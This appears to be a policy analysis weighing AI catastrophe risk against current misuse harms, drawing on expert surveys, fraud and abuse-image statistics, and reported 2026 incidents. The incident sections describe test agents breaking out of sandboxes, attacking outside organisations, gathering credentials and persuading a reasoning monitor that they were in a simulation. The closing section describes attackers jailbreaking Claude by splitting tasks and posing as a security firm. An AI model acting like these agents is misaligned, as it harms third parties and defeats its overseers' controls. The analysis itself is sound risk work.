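In this case, AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access. Out-Law reports that it had also disabled some of the models' safeguards and had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. Even so, the institute had not expected behaviour this serious, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

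AISI's 8% of runs can't be meaningfully compared with Anthropic's six in 141,006 (about one in 23,500), because AISI gave its agents internet access, while Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could conceivably have reached the internet. Neither figure estimates how often AI misbehaves in normal use.

The time it took to notice is more informative.

| Incident | When it began | How the tester found out | Delay |
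|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | A security alert on 19 July | 8 days |
| Claude models break into three organisations | April 2026 at the earliest | A search of old records on 23–24 July | Up to about 3 months |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January 2026 | A further search of records in August | About 7 months |
| Agents in AISI's tests act against real people and organisations | 25 July 2026 | Unusual data transfers on 28 July | Up to 3 days |

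Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, six days before OpenAI knew anything was wrong. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

A government institute reported the same kind of behaviour from its own tests. That makes it hard to believe the affair was a stunt to advertise how powerful the new models were, a possibility that Out-Law says some commentators raised. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR counted 44 incidents across the big developers, ranging from invented results to escapes from test environments. Inventing a result is much less alarming than breaking into a company, so the total is a poor guide to severity.

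### How much of this was the fault of the tests?

A sceptic can explain much of what happened without supposing that AI is hard to control. These were hacking tests in which the testers had turned off safeguards to measure what the models could do, and had either left internet access open or failed to block it properly. ExploitGym also contained many impossible tasks by mistake. Before the incident, 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

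The companies' later experiments partly support the sceptic. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the test can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Anthropic found that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents the company first disclosed.

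But the faults in the tests explain how the agents had the opportunity better than they explain why the agents took it. OpenAI's agents found weaknesses that nobody had known about, and found others after OpenAI repaired the damage. The behaviour began with agents that had not been told to hack. The earliest attempt in OpenAI's timeline, on 8 May, came from an agent that was supposed to fill in a spreadsheet. When it couldn't open some linked files, it tried to get round the block on internet access. Four days later another agent left a note asking other agents for a missing protein database. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that fed into its research model, and that the training had rewarded it.

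Anthropic tried to recreate the problem with a mock exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of trials. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the exercise could not establish whether they would hold back from a real target.

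Better monitoring may not be enough to solve this problem. Anthropic tested a new monitor that looks for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning. It would have caught the other incidents that the company examined in depth but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's live blocking tools did catch this behaviour reliably.

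### What the developers' own ratings are worth

Anthropic publishes reports on what it calls sabotage risk, the danger that a model's own misaligned actions will contribute to a later catastrophe. It judged this risk "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025), and reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 the following year. METR (2026) agreed with the Opus 4.6 verdict overall but thought several steps in the argument were weak. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

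An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into real systems in January, two months before METR's review, but Anthropic didn't discover this until August. Anthropic also admits that its checks before release did not detect misalignment this severe. The incident weakens the argument from a clean record, since a record can look clean because nobody has examined it. It doesn't refute the rating, which concerned the finished model and a far worse outcome.

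The phrase "very low but not negligible" is hard for a legislator to use when comparing the danger with fraud, because it could mean one in 1,000 or one in a million.

What companies give up may be better evidence of what they believe. After the July attack, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models intended for release, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. It described the delay as costly and the incident as a "warning shot". OpenAI was under public scrutiny and had reasons to look responsible, but it also had strong commercial reasons to keep training.

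In a November report that took the July incidents into account, the World Internet Conference still said the evidence for catastrophic and existential risk came mainly from capability tests and expert opinion, with "limited real-world exposure". That is a fair description of the evidence so far.

### Which premises the incidents support

The incidents are most relevant to the premise that AI systems may have goals their makers did not intend. Thorstad had objected that many recorded failures came from very simple programs, and that language models understand what people want. The agents in July were among the most capable in existence. They understood what OpenAI wanted, wrote down that they were outside the rules, and carried on. This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares predict, and it suggests that understanding is a weaker protection than Thorstad implied. The incidents do not answer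 his other objection, because the agents were trying to pass a test, and a system can pursue that goal far too hard without having any reason to end humanity.

The evidence on power-seeking is more mixed. OpenAI observed agents that stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access because these might be useful to the group. METR found agents that ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing so that others could learn from the results. This behavior looks like instrumental convergence, at least over a few days and for one kind of task. But collecting passwords is a normal part of hacking, so it would have been more surprising in agents assigned to translate documents. None of this evidence supports the claim that matters most to the decisive hypothesis, that AI systems would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

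People stopped the agents with ordinary measures. Hugging Face cut off access, and OpenAI ended the test runs and locked away the research model. Carlsmith expected that such failures might frighten people into correcting course, and to some extent these did. But he also described how correction could fail, as it did on a small scale in early July, when OpenAI found the intrusion, repaired the server and started again without understanding what the message board meant. OpenAI was never going to release the model responsible, so a legal duty that took effect at release would not have applied to it.

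Whether AI could defeat a determined effort to stop it remains untested, because nobody made such an effort for most of July. Nothing in the incident supports the premise that people could never undo the result, since Hugging Face could change its passwords and rebuild its servers. The evidence on whether AI could surpass people is mixed. The agents were highly skilled at one kind of work, but they also got in each other's way and spent days trying to beat a check that did not exist.

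How much this evidence should change someone's estimate depends on how much more likely such incidents are if AI is hard to control. In the earlier illustration, AI was equally likely to be hard or easy to control. The chance of catastrophe was about 0.53 if control was hard and close to zero if it was easy, or about 0.27 overall. If incidents like those of July are twice as likely when control is hard, the chance that control is hard rises from one half to two thirds, and the chance of catastrophe rises to about 0.35. If they are ten times as likely, the chance of catastrophe rises to about 0.48. If they are equally likely in both cases, it stays at about 0.27.

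A factor closer to two than ten seems right, because testers who give hacking agents impossible tasks, remove their safeguards and leave them within reach of the internet should expect some trouble even if AI is fairly easy to control. They had more reason to be surprised by the spreadsheet.

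## How probable is such a catastrophe, and how soon?

Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe run from less than one in 1,000 to more than one in five. The events range from a $100 billion loss to human extinction, and some estimates cover five years while others have no end date. Legislators have to sort the estimates by event and period before they can judge whether the danger is probable enough to weigh against present harms.

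### Estimates of very large harm

The expert study by Saeri and colleagues reports some of the highest near-term estimates. It was a Delphi study, in which 272 experts from 37 countries answered three rounds of questions between September and November 2025. After each round, they saw the other experts' anonymous answers and reasons and could change their own. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was in the five years to September 2030. They did this once assuming that companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risk, and once assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

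| Risk | Average chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, no new safeguards (95% interval) | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems) | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
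| False or misleading information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The 17% is an inference from the reported fall of eight points to 9%.

None of these figures estimates the chance of extinction. The study counts an outcome as catastrophic if it causes 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, but it also includes outcomes without any deaths, such as a total surveillance state or a worldwide breakdown of trust, which probably explains why false information scores as high as 12.8%. The categories also overlap, so adding the figures up would count some disasters twice. Saeri and colleagues concede that the thresholds may not be equally severe, since permanent authoritarian rule might be comparable to 100 million deaths rather than 1 million.

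The study is unusually useful for choosing between the two bills because it rates misuse (weapons and cyberattacks) and loss of control (AI pursuing its own goals) on the same scale. The two ratings differ by about four points, less than the uncertainty in the weapons figure alone, so on these numbers a legislator has little reason to rank one cause above the other. The experts estimated that safeguards would cut both risks roughly in half, but each expert had to imagine what the safeguards were, and the study did not ask whether any particular law would work.

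The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveys a standing panel about AI several times a year. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their answers from May and June 2026 about a far larger disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Panelists gave separate estimates for different scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

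| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An overall estimate from this table depends on how likely each scenario is. If there is a one-in-four chance of rapid progress, and progress is otherwise slow, the chance of catastrophe is about 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 4% by 2100. Even with rapid progress, the median expert expects most of the danger to come after 2030.

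The Institute's figures should be much lower than the Delphi study's because its threshold, about 800 million deaths, is 800 times as high, but this doesn't explain the whole gap. The Institute also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. Together, these imply about a 16% chance by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher chance to a single category of risk by 2030, with a threshold for deaths 20,000 times as high.

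Some of the difference may come from the nonfatal harms that the Delphi study counted, or from damage that builds up without any single event. The rest suggests that its experts were more pessimistic than the Institute's. A legislator should probably treat the Delphi percentages as high and rely more on the study's comparisons between risks.

### Estimates of extinction

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has led four surveys of AI researchers since 2016. She collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and analysed 1,580 responses. The main question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment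 of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. In the pooled answers to three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

Half of the researchers therefore think the chance is one in ten or more, but the main question has no end date. Somebody who expects the disaster in 2150 could answer 10% and still think the fraud bill should come first. When the previous round came out in January 2024, headlines announced a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. But the question does not isolate extinction, so respondents could also have been thinking of a future in which people survive but lose power. If they lost it gradually, the outcome would fit the accumulative hypothesis better than the decisive one.

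Many of the worried researchers are also hopeful. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) reported that 68% of respondents to the 2023 survey thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

Saeri and colleagues cite an older estimate, from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's 2023 results, of a roughly 3% chance that AI causes human extinction this century. Experts in a field tended to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did, a disagreement that the single figure obscures. Saeri and colleagues also report tournament estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for a catastrophe on the scale of 800 million deaths by 2030.

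People who work at AI companies sometimes give much higher figures. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next ten years at more than 10%. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes this correctly, but its opening summary changes the period to "this decade", which leaves about four years. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a survey of US officials about a different event, humans losing control of AI. As the summer's incidents showed, developers can lose control of AI systems for days without anybody dying.

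### What selection and wording do to the numbers

People who choose to answer a survey about AI risk may be more worried than people who ignore it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example. Before an event on AI risk at Harvard University, the median audience member chose a probability between 40% and 60% for AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment. In 2023, AI researchers had given a median of 5% to almost the same question. The surveys were more than two years apart and worded slightly differently, but people who attend an event on AI risk are clearly not typical.

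AI Impacts tries to avoid this. It writes to researchers individually, pays them, and doesn't mention risk in the invitation. The best evidence in its *FAQ* that this works comes from researchers who said they had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. In 2023 their median was also 5%, so people already worried about extinction can't be the reason for the headline figure. But this agreement is hardly reassuring about the quality of the estimate, because these researchers have barely considered the question. Some may write 5% to mean "very unlikely" without having a number in mind.

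The Delphi study is more exposed to selection bias. Its organisers let people nominate themselves, and experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that both features may have raised the estimates. Someone who has spent years studying AI weapons probably chose the subject because they thought it dangerous. Only nine of the experts worked for a leading AI company. Portfolio reports a similar gap in the AI Impacts survey, which draws its sample from venues where those companies now publish less. If their staff share Hubinger's view, their absence lowers the survey's result.

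Wording has an even larger effect on predicted dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first of Grace's surveys, defines high-level machine intelligence as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the latest survey, researchers gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. Asked instead when every occupation could be automated, they gave a date of 2098. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 56 years apart and the survey's organisers aren't sure why.

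Familiarity may also distort how experts compare AI with other dangers. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to*, that people tolerate risks they are used to and fear new ones. If so, people would tend to overrate an AI takeover and underrate online fraud. Hammitt's point is a reason to check the estimates against other evidence, but it isn't enough to determine how far to adjust them.

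### Why experts and forecasters disagree

Superforecasters give low estimates of catastrophe, but they seem to take AI seriously. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a smaller disaster, with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the median superforecaster gave it a 70% chance by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. So superforecasters can expect serious accidents and still doubt that one will kill a large part of humanity.

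The panel's written reasons help explain that doubt. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to adopt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of the population. Carlsmith's argument involves the same disagreement about correction. An expert who studies how safeguards fail can easily imagine the rules coming too late, while a forecaster who looks at how often predictions of the end of the world have come true will start from a very low probability.

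Neither superforecasters nor AI experts are obviously better at estimating this risk. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, such as elections and wars. They usually start from how often similar events have happened, which works well when there are similar events to count. But humanity has never lived alongside machines more capable than itself, and no one would survive an extinction to record it. Experts know more about the machines but have no comparable record of accurate forecasting.

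Waiting a decade won't show which estimates of extinction risk are right, either. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction this century at 10% and another at 1%, and both spread the risk evenly over 100 years. The first gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving the next ten years, and the second gives it 99.9%. These chances are too close for ten years of survival to show who was right, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts.

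Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, dismisses such claims for this reason. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she says scientific claims must be open to proof or disproof, or they begin to resemble religious arguments. Her criticism is fair against anyone who presents 10% as a measurement, but it is less helpful to a legislator, who has to decide something anyway. Not passing a law on releases also relies on an unstated guess about the risk. Grace makes this argument in AI Impacts' defence of the survey, but adds that readers should treat the forecasts as rough estimates and that the right response is often more careful analysis.

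Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are easier to check than forecasts of catastrophe, and recent ones have tended to underestimate how fast AI would improve. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent test results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In 2016, researchers in the AI Impacts surveys gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. By the end of 2024, that date had moved up to 2042.

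Someone who has underestimated AI's abilities has not necessarily underestimated the chance that it kills people. But if progress is faster than expected, the rapid scenario deserves more weight. In the earlier illustration, raising its probability from one in four to one in two would raise the chance of catastrophe by 2050 from 2% to 3%. That increase matters, but it is much smaller than the disagreement between the Institute's panel and people like Hubinger.

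### How soon could it happen?

Most forecasts of timing give a date for a level of AI ability rather than for a disaster. One of the faster forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimates that the length of task leading AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles every four to four and a half months. If that continued, the length would grow roughly sixfold to eightfold every year.

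Many researchers also think human-level AI is close or already here. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and another 19% within three to five years. The sample is small, but about 65% of it thought AGI already existed or would within five years. About 30% also thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

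The slow forecasts use a more demanding definition of AGI. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI that outperforms at least nine in ten professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. People often quote 2050 without that condition. An expert with these views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, which is half of 80%.

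Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, is more sceptical about the danger itself. In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, he told Broad and Metz, "We are very far away," and said he would worry far more about a virus escaping a laboratory and killing millions than about an AI doing so.

The fast and slow forecasts disagree less than their dates suggest, since a system could be as good as a well-trained person at many tasks long before it beats nearly all professionals at everything. Neither definition quite fits the decisive hypothesis, because a system that can break into thousands of computers might be dangerous while still poor at accountancy.

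### What "near-term" means for a law

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models in August 2026, five years and four months later. At the AI Futures Project's pace, the length of task AI can complete would double 14 to 16 times in that period, growing by a factor of roughly 19,000 to 65,000. The trend may well not last that long, but even a much slower one would leave legislators regulating systems very different from those they had in mind when they started.

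The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports that almost all of the foreign-policy specialists surveyed agreed that governments were failing to keep pace with AI, though they disagreed on most other things.

A danger is near-term for a legislator if it could arrive before a law begun later would take effect, even if its most likely date is decades away. If a legislature starts work at the end of 2026 and takes as long as the EU did, it could enforce the law from about spring 2032. If it waits five years to start, enforcement would begin in 2037. The risk of waiting is therefore a catastrophe between 2032 and 2037 that the earlier law could have prevented. Waiting makes no difference to a catastrophe before 2032, when neither law would be in force, or to one after 2037, provided that the later law would be just as good.

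In the Institute's figures, the median expert's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity rises, with rapid progress, from 1% by 2030 to 5% by 2050. Spread evenly, that is roughly 0.2 percentage points a year, or one point over the five years of delay. With slow progress, it is about a quarter of a point over the same period. The chance of extinction would be lower, and a law could prevent only part of it. How this risk compares with the harm from fraud depends on how the legislator values a small chance of an enormous loss.

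Hubinger's estimate gives a quite different result. A 10% risk spread evenly over the ten years from September 2026 is one percentage point a year, and more than half of it would fall before spring 2032. Anyone who believes this should want the bill on releases urgently but doubt that ordinary legislation can be in place in time. A narrow law might pass much faster than the EU's, though, which covers uses of AI across the economy.

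Governments can also act under laws they already have. On 12 June 2026 the US government used an export-control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this as restricting a release, because Anthropic had already released both. Its median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would block or limit an initial release on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030.

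## How much harm does misuse do now, and what can monitoring catch?

The case for taking the fraud bill first rests on harm that people are already suffering. That harm is easier to measure than the chance of extinction, but by less than one might expect. The official figures count complaints and reports rather than crimes, and they rarely separate what AI contributed from what criminals would have done anyway.

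In November 2026, a World Internet Conference study concluded that harm from AI is already most evident in three areas: misuse and crime, false information, and failures in critical systems such as hospitals and banks. Many of the failures come from errors and over-reliance rather than malice, so an office that looks for misuse would do little about them. The study cites a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, which recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. The monitor collects these automatically from news stories, so some of the rise may come from journalists writing more about AI.

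### Fraud and impersonation

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts the losses at $893 million, including $632 million from investment scams. Fraudsters use chatbots to hold thousands of different conversations with possible victims, and they use fake videos of celebrities or company bosses to recommend the investment. Victims also lost more than $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller clones the voice of a relative in trouble.

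HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports 1,008,597 online crime complaints in total, so about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses had a recorded link to AI.

The true share is probably higher. The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it mentions AI at all. That could include someone who lost money to a fake company that claimed to trade with AI, even if the fraudsters used none. But it leaves out victims who never realised they were talking to a chatbot, and the FBI thinks there are many of them, because investment scams of all kinds took more than $8 billion. The gap is even wider for business email fraud, where a criminal poses as a boss or supplier and asks for a payment. Someone reading a well-written email has no way of telling whether a person or AI wrote it. IC3 lists losses of $3 billion from this crime, with only about $30 million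 of that from complaints that mention AI.

Even a perfect count of frauds involving AI would not show how much AI adds, since investment fraud was already widespread before chatbots. Suppose fraudsters used AI to take half of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams in 2025. If AI raised those takings by a fifth, it added about $720 million; if it raised them by only 2%, it added about $84 million. Nobody knows which is closer, so legislators should treat $893 million as a rough indication of scale, not as the amount that better monitoring of AI would save.

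### Sexual deepfakes and child abuse images

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives American companies' reports of child sexual exploitation, counted 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024. The increase is alarming but misleading as a measure of AI misuse, because more than 1.1 million of the reports came from Amazon, which had scanned the data it uses to train AI models. Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre at Stanford University, reports that the 380,000 reports Amazon sent in the first half of 2025 came from matching files against a database of known abuse images of real children. According to Amazon, none concerned AI-generated material.

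NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks the total down:

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's training data, with no information police could act on | 1.1 million |
| A user engaging with or altering an abuse file with AI, without a text prompt | More than 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little detail to tell what it was | More than 133,000 |
| A user trying to generate abuse images from an uploaded file and a text prompt | More than 30,000 |
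| Material that companies found in training data | More than 12,000 |
| A user generating or possessing AI-made abuse images | More than 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | More than 3,000 |

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 reports about offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate such material. That is about an eighth of the headline figure.

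Companies also miss or fail to flag much AI-generated material. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while reporting companies flagged about 11,000, even though the reporting form has let them do so since October 2023.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that traces abuse images online, works on a smaller scale because its analysts assess each image. *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse material reached record high in 2025* (Henrys, 2026) puts the IWF's 2025 total at 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, against just over 4,500 in all of 2025. Some showed children under two (IWF, 2026). These numbers depend partly on how hard the analysts look, but children's own reports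 have also risen. A service that helps children block intimate images had already received 420 reports of faked or manipulated pictures in 2026, against 397 in all of 2025.

What AI adds is easier to see here than in fraud. NCMEC has dealt with cases in which a child refused to send a nude picture, and the offender made one with AI and used it for blackmail. Before such tools existed, refusing would have protected the child from that kind of blackmail. Teenagers also use "nudify" apps on ordinary photographs of their classmates, which few of them could have altered convincingly a few years ago. NCMEC has identified more than 275 victims of AI-generated abuse images, and many of the offenders had direct access to the child. The counts cover only children, so they omit a woman whose colleague uses such an app on her photograph.

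Trends in these reports can also mislead because reporting laws change. A 2024 law required American companies to report child sex trafficking and online enticement, and in 2025 trafficking reports rose by 323%. NCMEC attributes the rise to the law bringing existing crimes to light. If the bill on misuse passes and includes a duty to report, recorded misuse will jump too, and someone will present the jump as proof that the bill has failed.

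### Cyberattacks and influence operations

Hacking victims seldom learn what tools the attacker used, so complaint data are nearly useless for measuring AI's role in hacking. In the FBI's AI-related complaints for 2025, ransomware, malware, data breaches and botnets together account for 130 complaints and about $6.3 million. The 16 ransomware complaints among them record no losses, partly because the FBI leaves out the cost of lost business and repairs. Developers can see what people ask their models to do, so their disclosures are better evidence that AI-assisted attacks happen, but poor evidence of how common they are.

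Influence operations are harder still to measure, since the harm consists of changed votes or lost trust. The World Internet Conference describes a fake video announcing that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn from Ireland's 2025 presidential election. The platform removed it after people reported it, and Connolly still won. In May 2024, OpenAI's first report on covert influence campaigns that used its models described five and found no sign that AI had meaningfully increased the audience of any of them. Models have improved greatly since then. Counts of fake videos measure only attempts, and nobody has a good estimate of what the attempts achieve.

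Impersonating officials falls somewhere between influence and fraud. Since April 2025 the FBI has recorded a campaign of messages that use AI-generated voices of senior US officials to gain access to accounts, information or money.

### Misuse that could become catastrophic

None of the harms described so far comes close to the thresholds for catastrophe. Grey and Segerie explain that misuse might still reach them, because AI could let one motivated person do what used to take a team of experts and a lot of money. Biological weapons are the standard example because the expertise to make them has always been scarce.

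*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks resembling the steps needed to build a virus, either with AI models or with only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core tasks. Pooling results across tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

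This trial is the best available evidence on how much AI helps a beginner in a real laboratory, and it should lower our estimate of the danger from mid-2025 models. But with only four successes in one group and five in the other, the trial could easily have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to exist.

Later assessments by developers are more worrying, but they concern well-resourced groups rather than beginners. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. This assessment doesn't contradict the trial, because a model that can't turn a beginner into a virologist could still save a trained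 team months of work. However, outsiders can't easily check the assessment. The World Internet Conference cites an April 2026 statement by international experts that AI's growing skill at tasks such as designing pathogens is lowering the expertise needed for misuse. It adds that, unlike fraud and cyberattacks, biological misuse has not yet produced frequent incidents.

Evidence on cyberattacks is stronger because testers can run the whole attack safely on practice networks. The UK's AISI found that leading models given explicit instructions and network access could carry out multi-step attacks on their own if nobody was defending the network. In its July 2026 assessment, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 could not yet complete an entire attack against a well-defended target.

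In September AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that other organisations install, so one success can spread to all of them. Nobody had asked the model to do this, so it is an example of AI acting without a human wrongdoer, but the model could presumably do the same at a criminal's request. The attacks were simulated, and the public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests.

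A supply-chain attack might well cause $100 billion in damage, enough for Saeri and colleagues to count it as catastrophic, but it is much harder to see how one would cause an existential catastrophe. Engineered disease is a more likely route from misuse to that outcome. Monitoring has the least room for error there, because a single undetected attempt could be enough.

### How monitoring works

Monitoring involves several jobs, which different organisations carry out:

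1. The developer's software screens conversations and blocks or flags those that resemble known misuse.
2. Investigators examine the account behind a flag, including its earlier requests, payments and links to other accounts.
3. The developer checks who its customers are before giving them risky abilities. OpenAI, for example, limits Astra's full hacking ability to a small group of testers.
4. The developer tells other companies what it found, so that a banned user can't simply move to a rival.
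5. It reports serious cases to the authorities and warns the victims.
6. Platforms take down the harmful content, and police and prosecutors pursue the people responsible.

The system for reporting child abuse images is a good guide to how monitoring works in practice, because American law requires companies to report the material they become aware of. The system handled 21.3 million reports in 2025. When NCMEC's staff confirm that an image shows abuse, they create a hash of it, a digital fingerprint that lets other companies recognise copies without looking at them. NCMEC also sent 172,000 notices asking companies to review content, and images and videos came down in 2.6 days on average.

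The system has weaknesses that a new office for AI misuse would inherit. A newly generated image matches no fingerprint, so a person or less reliable software has to judge it. Sharing is voluntary, and although more than 2,000 companies have registered to make reports, only 78 use NCMEC's list of fingerprints. More than a tenth of companies' reports in 2025 lacked enough detail to show where the crime took place, so NCMEC couldn't refer them to local police. Several AI developers had some of the worst records, including Elon Musk's xAI and the chatbot company Character Technologies, though xAI's reports improved early in 2026.

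Arrests depend less on the developer. IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026) describes how, in April 2026, the FBI worked with police from Dubai and China to close at least nine cryptocurrency fraud centres. The Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers* reports another operation, in which American prosecutors restrained $700 million in cryptocurrency and seized 503 scam websites. Neither announcement presents AI as the target. Fraud is a crime whatever tools the fraudster uses, and a legislature that wants fewer victims may do more good by paying for such investigators than by requiring AI companies to search harder for misuse. This is perhaps the best argument for the bill on misuse, though it has little to do with AI policy.

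### An espionage campaign, from detection to response

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic's staff noticed suspicious activity by users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. They investigated for about ten days, closed accounts as they identified them, warned the organisations under attack and contacted the authorities. On 13 November the company published a report on the campaign, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002.

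The group had tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

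Claude's training should have led it to refuse. The attackers got round this by splitting the work into small technical tasks that each looked harmless, and by telling the model it was helping a security company test its clients' defences. A filter that judged each request separately had little evidence of an attack. The attack was much easier to see across whole accounts, where there were thousands of requests, often several a second.

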